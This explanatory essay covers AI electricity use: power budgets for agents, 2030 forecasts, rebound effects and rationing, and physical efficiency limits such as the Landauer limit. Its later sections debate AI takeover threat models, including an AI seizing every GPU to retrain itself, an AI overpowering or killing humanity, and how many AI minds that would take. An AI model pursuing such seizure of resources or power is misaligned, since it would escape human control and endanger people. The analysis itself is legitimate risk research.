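| 4.3 kW (heavy agent, long prompts) | 230,000 | 750 million |
| 20 kW (Byrnes's example) | 50,000 | 160 million |

The 4.3 kW in the table covers about eight agents, or roughly 0.5 kW each, so agents have so far been much closer to Cannell's 1 kW than to Byrnes's hypothetical 20 kW. A ceiling of 250 million is therefore much too low for agents like today's, though it could be about right for a more capable system that needed far more computing.

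However, no country would give AI all its electricity. All data centres together used 1.7% of the world's supply in 2025, an average of 55 GW. That much power would run about 150 million heavy agents with medium prompts, but fewer than 3 million of Byrnes's machines. Byrnes's machines use so much power that the supply of electricity would limit their numbers long before its price did.

Cannell also thought that chips were by far the tighter limit in 2023, when Nvidia was making a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks alone. Byrnes replied to Cannell that even 5,000 brain-equivalents might be enough for AI to seize power, which was his main worry. A cap on the number of AI workers limits how much of the economy they can staff, but it offers little protection against a few very capable systems.

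A 2025 forum post, *Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?*, counted tasks instead of workers. It estimated that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used more than 1 kWh per task, so 30,000 TWh a year would power at most 30 trillion tasks. The post's guess that human-level tasks would take at least a hundred times as much energy lowered the limit to 300 billion a year, or fewer than a billion a day. The energy industry alone employs about 67 million people, so the post concluded that AI would need hardware much more like the brain before it could run a civilisation.

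The hundredfold guess came from the steep rise in cost as models improved on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. One commenter objected that a new ability may be very expensive in the first model that has it and get cheaper later. That objection has held up well. GLM 5.2 used about 0.12 kWh for an average professional task in 2026, while the post's guess implies 100 kWh. At 0.12 kWh, the same electricity would power about 250 trillion attempts a year. The tasks aren't the same, and many attempts fail, but the gap is far too large for the original estimate to be right.

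### Forecasts for 2030

How much power AI will have is harder to say, partly because forecasters measure different things. In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres of every kind worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, with consumption by AI-focused sites tripling in five years. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a newer figure of roughly 1,000 TWh, which Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) attributes to the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

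To estimate US electricity demand, Smith and colleagues start with the servers and chips that market analysts expect manufacturers to ship. They assume AI chips are retired after five years, multiply the number of machines still in use by their average power draw, and add storage, networks and cooling. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of American electricity. It falls to 578 TWh with 15% fewer AI chips, and rises to 782 TWh if inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle. Combining all the low assumptions gives 521 TWh, and all the high ones 843 TWh.

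EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, based its 2026 forecast on existing and announced construction projects and on assumptions about how many of them developers will finish. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* reports a range of 383 to 793 TWh and treats it as a noisy guide to where developers want power.

Other forecasts cover AI alone. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), prepared with Epoch AI, put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and forecast more than 50 GW by 2030. Extrapolations from chip deliveries, capital spending and data-centre records gave broadly similar results. Ostrovsky reaches 100 GW by assuming that recent growth continues until the end of the decade.

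The lowest estimate comes from the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2026), in *AI Electricity use*. OpenAI spent about $8 billion answering queries in 2025, according to its accounts. Quiggin assumed that a quarter of this went to electricity at 10 cents per kWh, which gives 20 TWh, or 0.5% of American demand. He doubled that to include other companies and applied growth of 15% a year, so AI's share rises from 1% in 2025 to 2% in 2030.

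The table converts all these forecasts to the same units. For the two that give capacity, the conversion uses an average draw of 70% of that capacity, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | TWh a year | Average GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, reported by Euronews | World, all data centres | 1,000 | 114 |
| IEA, April 2026 | World, all data centres | 950 | 108 |
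| Smith and colleagues | US, all data centres | 649 (521–843) | 74 (59–96) |
| EPRI 2026, reported by Mytton | US, all data centres | 383–793 | 44–91 |
| Ostrovsky | US, AI only | 610 | 70 |
| EPRI 2025 | US, AI only | More than 310 | More than 35 |
| John Q | US, AI only | 80 | 9 |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. If Smith and colleagues' central estimate and the IEA's latest figure were both right, the United States would use about two-thirds of the world's data-centre electricity, compared with roughly 45% in the IEA's earlier projections. One reason is that Smith and colleagues assume every custom AI chip, including all of Google's TPUs, goes to the United States. They acknowledge that some go elsewhere, and partly for that reason they include a scenario with fewer chips.

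EPRI's 2025 starting point looks too low. Epoch AI later estimated that the world had 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of that year. If even half of that was in the United States, American capacity was three times EPRI's August figure.

Quiggin overestimates some inputs and underestimates others. Electricity is about 7% of the cost of computing at a typical American site, rather than the quarter Quiggin assumes, and OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could have used only about 17 TWh in a full year. But OpenAI had about 6% of the world's AI capacity, so doubling its consumption leaves out most of the industry. The assumed growth is also slow for a sector whose electricity use rose 50% in 2025.

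His better argument is about demand. He thinks most people use free chatbots and won't pay much for better ones, and that businesses have been disappointed by their returns. He calculates that justifying AI companies' share prices would take extra electricity equal to half of current American demand, which he calls impossible. With electricity at 7% of costs, though, the same calculation gives about 14% of current demand, or roughly 570 TWh, which is within Smith and colleagues' range for all data centres. Revenue has also grown much faster than he expected it could. Ostrovsky reports that the fastest-growing developer's revenue has risen about tenfold a year.

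None of this shows that enough power will be available. Smith and colleagues deliberately leave out limits on grid supply, so their forecast is of how much power the chips would use if operators could plug them all in. They estimate that running all the chips would take 148 GW of grid connections, twice the average draw, because data centres use only about half of the connection capacity they request. The IEA does consider shortages, and thinks these have made the highest forecasts for the next few years less likely.

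The forecasts for American AI can be converted into a number of heavy workers. If hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year for five years, the power each worker needs falls by a factor of 5.4, to about 0.07 kW with medium prompts and 0.8 kW with long ones.

| Average power for American AI | Medium prompts, 2025 efficiency | Medium prompts, 2030 efficiency | Long prompts, 2030 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
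| 9 GW | 25 million | 135 million | 11 million |
| 35 GW | 97 million | 520 million | 43 million |
| 70 GW | 190 million | 1 billion | 87 million |

Allowing for training and partly loaded servers would cut every figure by more than half. Some of the chips running in 2030 will also be several years old, which would lower the figures further. But the table leaves out improvements in software and models, which have recently saved more energy than improvements in chips. Long prompts reduce the number of workers twelvefold, a larger effect than the eightfold difference between the 9 GW and 70 GW power forecasts.

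### When efficiency raises total energy use

Total energy is the amount of work multiplied by the energy used per unit of work. If the work grows *g*-fold in a year and the energy per unit falls *h*-fold, total energy changes by a factor of *g* ÷ *h*, so it rises whenever the work grows faster than efficiency improves.

Chips account for only part of the improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of hardware improves by 40% a year, and EPRI assumed 33 to 52%. But the IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If better chips cut it 1.4-fold, then better software, smaller models and fuller batches must together have cut it about sevenfold.

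Some new hardware may do better than the trend. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports that, in Nvidia's measurements of coding agents, Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. Ibarra and colleagues measured a 5.4-fold gain in early tests, which is probably a safer figure for planning than Nvidia's best case.

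| Growth in work over a year | Fall in energy per unit of work | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | Falls by 7% |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | Rises 2.1-fold |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | Stays the same |
| 15-fold | 10-fold | Rises by 50% |

The bottom row roughly matches 2025, when AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. If a fixed task really took a tenth of the energy, they did the equivalent of about fifteen times as many of those tasks. Much of that work was probably harder tasks rather than more of the old ones.

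Efficiency can itself cause some of this growth, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

Suppose a new chip halves both the price of a token and the energy needed to produce it. Total energy use then falls by 30% if customers buy 1.4 times as many tokens, and rises by 40% if they buy 2.8 times as many. It rises whenever they more than double their purchases, which happens if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut increases use by more than 1%.

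Saving only electricity would produce very little rebound. If electricity is 7% of the cost of a token, halving electricity use lowers that cost by only 3.5%, and few customers would notice. The large rebounds come from better chips and models, which also make the hardware more productive.

AI's electricity use depends heavily on what it is used for. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Giving 30 million engineers a heavy coding agent with medium prompts would take about 95 TWh. One of Quiggin's readers argued that agents use so many more tokens than chatbots that energy use may keep rising despite better efficiency. Another argued that only users' budgets limit the demand for agents. Quiggin replied that businesses now seem much less likely to pay huge sums for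 agents, mainly because an agent's errors carry through to later steps, whereas people can check a chatbot's answers as they go.

It is hard to tell how much of the growth is rebound, because models became more capable as they became cheaper, and people would have used better models more even at the old price. Training is a cleaner example of rising total energy, because developers choose how much computing to use. EPRI found that the computing used for leading training runs had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better hardware and runs that last 10 to 20% longer each year offset part of this growth, but the power needed for one run still grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year.

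A fixed power supply can run more AI workers as efficiency improves. An efficiency improvement of 40% a year doubles the number in about two years. The cap in the power-budget argument therefore applies at any given moment, but it rises over time even if nobody builds another power station.

### Sharing a fixed supply

Suppose customers want 5 million heavy workers with medium prompts, but the provider has 1 GW for inference, which is enough to run 2.8 million. The provider could close the gap in several ways.

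| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the price | 2.8 million workers run in full, and customers give up the other 2.2 million |
| Limit everyone's use | All 5 million run, with 55% of the tokens they want |
| Move some work to a smaller model | 2.1 million use the large model and 2.9 million use the smaller one |

The last row assumes that the smaller model uses 23% as much energy as the larger one, the ratio of Gemma 4 31B to GLM 5.2 in Zeinali and colleagues' tests. All 5 million workers keep running, but those on the smaller model do less valuable work.

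When prices rise, the power goes to whoever can earn the most from it, which favours a software company over a student. In May 2026, output tokens from GPT-5.5 already cost 7.5 times as much as those from Kimi K2.6, according to Epoch AI. If a power shortage leaves large models mainly to valuable uses such as coding, people using smaller models might not lose much, because small models improve quickly. Kimi K2.6 nearly matched what GPT-5 had achieved the previous August.

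Subscriptions have a fixed monthly price, so providers ration them with usage limits. In late August 2026, OpenAI restored a five-hour cap for ChatGPT Plus customers using its Work and Codex services, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). Anthropic announced a permanent 25% increase in the weekly limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, just as a temporary 50% increase was due to end. The limits would therefore fall from 150% of their original level to 125%, as The AI Downside's *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) points out. Usage limits like these don't show whether power was in short supply.

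Limits that apply only at busy times waste less than limits that apply all day. Moving work to quiet hours lets the same machines and grid connection do more. In Smith and colleagues' scenario with busier inference servers, average use rises from 20% to 30% of capability, so the servers do 50% more work. Total data-centre electricity use rises by only 21%, even though the scenario also assumes higher idle power.

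Providers can also charge more for long prompts. One heavy worker with 128,000-token prompts uses as much power as twelve with 25,000-token prompts, so an engineer who trims the code sent with each request frees capacity for other people.

Training new models also uses power that developers could use to serve customers. EPRI expects a single leading training run to need more than 4 GW by 2030. At 2025 efficiency, that much power could run about 11 million heavy workers with medium prompts, so a developer with a fixed supply would have to decide how many customers to stop serving while it trained its next model.

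## Physical limits on efficiency and what they imply for superintelligence

Better chips can do more computation with the same power, but physics sets a minimum energy for some of their operations. A few writers have used this minimum to argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can't arrive suddenly, or can't arrive at all on today's kind of hardware. Their arguments depend on how far brains and computers are from the minimum. Published estimates of that gap range from a factor of about 10 to 10<sup>20</sup>, largely because they count different operations.

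### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. Before the erasure, a memory cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to gain what the cell lost, and they do so by warming up. The least heat this can release is

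*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. One joule could erase about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

The amount is so small that physicists did not measure it until around 2012. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the experiment, in which they used a laser to trap a tiny bead in a pair of wells and tracked its movement between them.

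The limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases about eight bits. If it kept enough information to run every step backwards, it would erase nothing and could in theory use much less energy. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, a survey of the theory, traces this idea, called reversible computing, to work by Charles Bennett in 1973. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, published by the research funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, Wolpert reports that statistical physicists pay the idea little attention because they view it as a non-starter. Today's chips and the brain both compute irreversibly.

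### Reliability and wires

A practical computer needs more energy per bit than the Landauer limit, because heat can flip a weakly held bit. If an energy barrier *E* holds a switch in position, the chance that heat pushes it over is roughly *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>. At the Landauer limit, which is 0.018 electronvolts (eV), that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. At 0.1 eV it is about 2%. At 1 eV it is less than one in 10<sup>16</sup>, but a GPU performs 10<sup>19</sup> switching operations each second, so there would still be many errors every second.

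In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell used 1 eV as the energy of a reliable bit, which is 56 times the Landauer limit. He gave an error rate of one in 10<sup>25</sup> at that energy. By the formula above, that rate requires closer to 1.5 eV, but the difference hardly affects what follows.

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles one nanometre long, each using the energy of one bit to pass the signal to the next. This gives about 100 femtojoules (10<sup>−13</sup> joules) per bit per millimetre of wire, or about 10 femtojoules with weak signals and elaborate error correction. Wires on real chips fall in that range.

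Suppose a brain-sized model has 10<sup>15</sup> bits of weights, stored in memory 3 centimetres from the calculating circuits. Reading them all once takes 3 kilojoules, and reading them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this because each synapse, the junction between two neurons, both stores a weight and applies it. Only the neurons' output signals have to travel, which is about 10,000 times less data. A GPU can't store and apply weights in the same place, so it relies on batching to spread the energy of each reading over many inputs.

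### Cannell's estimate for the brain

To find out how close the brain is to its practical limit, Cannell estimated the least energy that conventional methods would need to do the same work. He started with the wiring, which his figures imply is about a billion metres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits a second. At 10<sup>−19</sup> joules per bit per nanometre, sending these signals takes 1 watt, or perhaps 0.1 watts if they are slower or less reliable.

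The brain has about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, each active about once every two seconds, so it performs around 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations a second. Cannell treats each operation as an analog multiplication, in which the strength of a signal represents a number. Precision takes a lot of energy in such a system, because many charged particles are needed to average out the noise. Eight-bit precision needs about 100,000 of them at 0.1 eV each, or roughly 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per operation. The synapses therefore need at least 0.1 watts, or 1 watt if each performs ten simple operations at a time.

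Together, the wiring and synapses need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum. He describes this as "at or within an OOM or so" of the limit (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten).

GPUs provide a cross-check. A GPU of 2021 had over 10<sup>10</sup> transistors, about half of them switching a billion times a second. At 1 eV a switch, the GPU would need about 1 watt, but it used about 100. Allowing for the wires that each transistor needs, Cannell thought GPUs probably used closer to ten times the practical minimum energy than a hundred times. A GPU used 30 times as much power as a brain to do about as many operations, so the brain had to be near its limit too.

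The result takes the brain's way of working as given. Cannell defends 8-bit precision by citing measurements of synapses and experience with training AI, but a different design might think equally well with fewer or less precise operations. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. This is compatible with Cannell's estimate, which starts from the energy used by a reliable bit and a conventional wire, both already far above the Landauer limit.

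The forecast for chips has held up less well. Citing earlier work on the end of miniaturisation, Cannell expected GPUs to become only about three times more energy-efficient than in 2021. At the recent trend of 40% a year, they would have reached that limit in little more than three years, and efficiency is still improving. One reason is that chips now use shorter numbers, which need fewer switches to process, so efficiency can improve even if the energy of each switch can't fall further. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell noted that the industry had gone from 32 bits to 16, was moving to 8, and would probably end up at about 4.

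### A gap of ten and a gap of 10<sup>19</sup>

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a much larger figure. It treats a token as 12 bits of information, so the Landauer limit for a token is 12 × *kT* ln 2, or 3.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules. It takes the actual energy per token to be 1.8 joules, a mid-range estimate for current models. That is about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times the limit, and the paper concludes that AI hardware is 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> times less efficient than physics allows.

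Nearly all of this gap comes from counting only the bits in the answer and leaving out the operations that produce them. Producing a token takes around 10<sup>12</sup> calculations, each involving many transistor switches. If a calculation takes 10,000 switches (an assumption for illustration), a token takes 10<sup>16</sup>, at 1.8 × 10<sup>−16</sup> joules each. Each switch then uses about 60,000 times the Landauer limit, within the range of 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> that Litowitz and colleagues give for modern chips. The remaining factor of about 10<sup>15</sup> is the number of switches per bit of output.

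The same method gives almost the same result for a person. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about 10 tokens a second. At 10 watts, the brain would use about 1 joule per token.

| What is compared | Minimum | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transistor switching in a 2021 GPU, with a reliable 1 eV switch | 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> J | 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> J | About 100 |
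| One second of brain activity, with the same synaptic and wiring work at Cannell's minimum | 0.2–2 J | 10 J | 5–50 |
| One token from an AI model, with erasing 12 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> J | 1.8 J | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| One token of human thought, with erasing 12 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> J | 1 J | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

So the brain's energy use can be within a factor of 50 of one limit and a factor of 10<sup>19</sup> above another. Cannell's ratio indicates how much energy better components could save if they did the same work. The larger ratio is arithmetically correct but a poor guide to what engineers might achieve, because it would measure the possible savings only if a computer could produce a token while erasing almost no information. That would take either reversible computing or a way to reach the answer in extremely few steps.

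### What the prize competition found

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't judge it himself, offered a prize for checking the physics. Four people received $150 each, including Byrnes and the pseudonymous writers DaemonicSigil and spxtr. Together they seriously weakened the claim that Cannell's limits were fundamental.

DaemonicSigil had already objected to the reliability argument in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A bit may need 1 eV to hold it steady, but a computer that erases the bit can in principle recover all of that energy except *kT* ln 2, which becomes heat. DaemonicSigil also calculated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs no more than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV in Cannell's analog version. Cannell replied that conventional computers do lose all of each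 bit's energy, and that his limits applied only to them.

A later post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, led to a narrower dispute. Cannell argued there that low average energy use over many erasures doesn't prove that a machine can use that little energy to erase one particular bit reliably, as a logic circuit must.

Cannell's argument about wires fared worse. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, and Byrnes pointed out that all the data on Earth travels around the Sun every year using practically no energy. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a calculation for a case closer to electronics, 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. If 1 watt is sent in at one end, 0.094 watts comes out at the other, which is still enough to carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far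 below the 10 that Cannell claimed as a lower bound.

Such a cable is far too thick for a chip. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes explained why chips do so much worse. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a 0.7-millivolt signal would be clear enough to send along a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose roughly 500,000 times more energy than they would at 0.7 millivolts.

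Saving that energy would take billions of microscopic voltage converters, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes knew of laboratory prototypes but didn't expect them in commercial chips soon. He and Cannell agreed that wires would keep using a lot of energy for some time, but disagreed about whether the cause was physics or engineering.

Cannell came to regret using the word "fundamental". He still thought that nerve fibres and chip wires using similar amounts of energy for their size suggested a trade-off that is hard to escape, because evolution and engineers developed them separately from different materials. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and judged the tile model probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. The brain may be hard to beat with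 irreversible switches and ordinary wires, but that is a limit of ordinary engineering, and no law of physics rules out a much better thinking machine.

### From efficiency to a slow takeoff

Cannell cared about the brain's efficiency because it affects how quickly AI could improve. If the brain were a million times less efficient than practical limits allow, computers that matched it could still become a million times more efficient. He thought this might take two decades at the usual pace, or much less if AI systems designed their own successors. If the brain is already near the limit, computers that match it will have little room left to improve their efficiency, and a sudden jump is much less likely.

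*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues against a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who predicts human extinction. In Cannell's summary, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code to improve itself many times over, builds molecular machines and kills everyone within days or hours. Yudkowsky had described the brain as about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

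In Cannell's example, one human-equivalent mind needs 10 kW of GPUs, and overpowering humanity takes ten billion such minds. Without efficiency gains, they would need 100 terawatts, about 30 times the world's average electricity supply in 2025. A millionfold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 100 megawatts, which a single data centre can draw. This version of the scenario is therefore possible only if efficiency can improve that much.

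Cannell thought a millionfold improvement on the brain's energy efficiency wasn't possible. The brain uses about 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each synaptic operation, so a millionfold reduction would leave less than 1 eV, too little for one reliable bit. He didn't expect molecular machines to help either, because living cells are already molecular machines and copy their DNA with close to the minimum energy. Energy might not limit early AGI, but Cannell insisted that it would be "a taut constraint" on superintelligence.

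A follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), put a limit on how fast an AI could improve by retraining itself. Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a day. Training a human-level system would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and each further step would take ten times more than the one before. If human-level training took 10<sup>26</sup>, an AI that seized every GPU would need ten days for the first step. If it took 10<sup>24</sup>, the AI could complete two steps in just over a day, but the third would take ten more days.

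This limit is already much looser. Assuming OpenAI's ratio of computing to power, the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 27 million Nvidia H100s, the leading chip when Cannell wrote. An AI using all of that capacity could complete even the ten-day step in about nine hours. But it would have to take control of nearly every AI chip and train across all of them, which Cannell considered unlikely. He also argued that each year of hardware growth makes the rest of the world, with its own AI systems, harder to overpower.

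### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is that a machine doesn't have to be efficient to be dangerous. Kokotajlo argued this mostly from what a rich developer can afford. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, habryka argued that a superintelligence could be a brain as big as a factory, and that one power station might supply enough energy for it to disempower humanity.

Cannell called this "wildly ridiculous". He wrote that a gigawatt could run about a million GPUs, that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year, and that the data centre would probably cost over $100 billion. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the model it produced could overpower humanity. Three years later, Amazon's New Carlisle site has passed a gigawatt, and a new gigawatt of capacity costs less than half of what Cannell expected. No AI has overpowered humanity, so his doubt about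 what a gigawatt could do has not been refuted, but building a brain the size of a factory took only a few years and a large budget.

People also disagreed about the number of minds. One critic thought ten billion was far too many and ten million would be enough, and that even ten million was generous because people coordinate so badly. Byrnes thought 5,000 might be enough. The table shows the power each number of minds would need at Cannell's 10 kW per mind, at the 0.6 kW or so that a current office agent uses with cooling included, and at the 20 watts of a human brain.

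| Human-equivalent minds | At 10 kW each | At 0.6 kW each | At 20 W each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 MW | 3 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 10 million | 100 GW | 6 GW | 0.2 GW |
| 10 billion | 100,000 GW | 6,000 GW | 200 GW |

Current agents can't do everything a person can, so the middle column may be too low. Even so, the number of minds affects the result more than efficiency does. Assuming ten billion minds instead of 5,000 changes the result two-million-fold, while the efficiency gap between Cannell's GPUs and the brain changes it 500-fold. Nobody knows the right number of minds, and it can't be derived from physics.

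More power can also make an AI run faster. Cannell estimated that a brain-like computer running a thousand times faster than the brain would draw about 10 kW. Nobody has built such a machine, and GPUs are better at running many copies of a large model than at running one copy very fast. But training is already much faster than human learning. By Cannell's estimate, GPT-4 took in more than 100 human lifetimes of experience in about three months. He expects AI to become much smarter than people, "mainly because they will run faster using much more power", but disputes that this could happen overnight.

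The supply of energy can also grow quickly, as China's recent construction of generating capacity shows. Byrnes argued that making enough chips is far harder than making enough solar panels to run them. Energy therefore limits superintelligence only weakly over years, but firmly over the days or weeks of Yudkowsky's scenario, because an AI could then use only the power stations and chips that already existed.

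Better software might get around the cap even in that short time, and this is the weakest part of Cannell's case. He argued that a vastly better method than neural networks probably doesn't exist, because evolution and human researchers both arrived at them, but he admitted that this argument was "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. The energy needed for a given AI task has since fallen at least tenfold a year, mostly through software and smaller models, which suggests that there was more efficiency left to gain than his argument implied. But the gains have come in many steps over years, which is closer to the smooth path he predicted than to a sudden jump.

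### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, went much further than Cannell. They argued that a superintelligence built from today's kind of chips would need far more power than any industrial country can generate. Their estimate multiplies four numbers:

power needed = *E* × *f* × *G* × *s*

| Term | Meaning | Value | Basis |
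|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | Power of one brain | 12 W | Biology |
| *f* | Energy a computer uses relative to a brain | 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | A detailed simulation of brain tissue |
| *G* | Number of people to outdo | 8 billion, or 1 | World population, or a single person |
| *s* | Margin of superiority | 3 | Human brain size relative to a chimpanzee's |

An AI that surpassed one person would need 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, or 800 times American generating capacity. Surpassing all of humanity would take 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, about a fiftieth of the Sun's output.

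Almost everything depends on *f*, which comes from a simulation of 10 million mouse neurons in great biological detail by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. The simulation drew 270 kW and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, making it about 30,000 times slower than nature. Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, which gives 2.7 GW, then divided by 12 watts and multiplied by 30,000 to account for the slow speed. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>, but they made an arithmetic error and got 9 × 10<sup>8</sup>. Correcting it reduces their final figures to a quarter, but the single-person case still comes to 200 times American capacity.

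The main problem with the estimate is that it is based on a simulation. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take a supercomputer, yet adding two numbers takes almost no energy. Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection and answered that an artificial mind needn't copy the brain's biology but must do the same amount of computation, and that even a thousandfold saving from a leaner design would not solve the problem. With that saving and the corrected arithmetic, however, outdoing one person would take about 240 GW, a fifth of American generating capacity, so the saving they allow is enough to refute the weaker form of their claim.

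The Landauer limit gives another test of whether matching the brain requires the computing power of a detailed biophysical simulation. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan calls bounds based on the limit a helpful answer to people who think it does. At body temperature, the brain's 12 watts could power at most 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second. The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human brain running at normal speed, would need about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations a second. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, that is a hundred times more than the brain's energy supply allows. Most of the simulation's arithmetic therefore describes the brain's chemistry and isn't computation that the brain performs, unless the brain computes reversibly, which nobody in this debate believes.

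Measurements of working AI systems support the same conclusion. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply that a computer would need about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts to match one person. The GLM 5.2 agent that Zeinali and colleagues tested on professional tasks needs about 600 watts, roughly 500 billion times less. Stiefel and Coggan don't accept success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence, and an agent that writes good reports still can't build a footpath, their example of a job that takes more computation than it seems to. But the missing abilities would have to require extraordinary amounts of power to account for a difference that large.

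With the agent's 600 watts, *f* in their equation is 50. A system three times as capable as one person would then draw 1.8 kW. Outdoing all eight billion people combined by the same factor would still take 14,400 GW, more than four times the world's electricity supply, so the stronger form of the claim holds if superintelligence has to exceed humanity's combined thinking. If it only had to outdo a million people, it would need 1.8 GW, slightly less power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.
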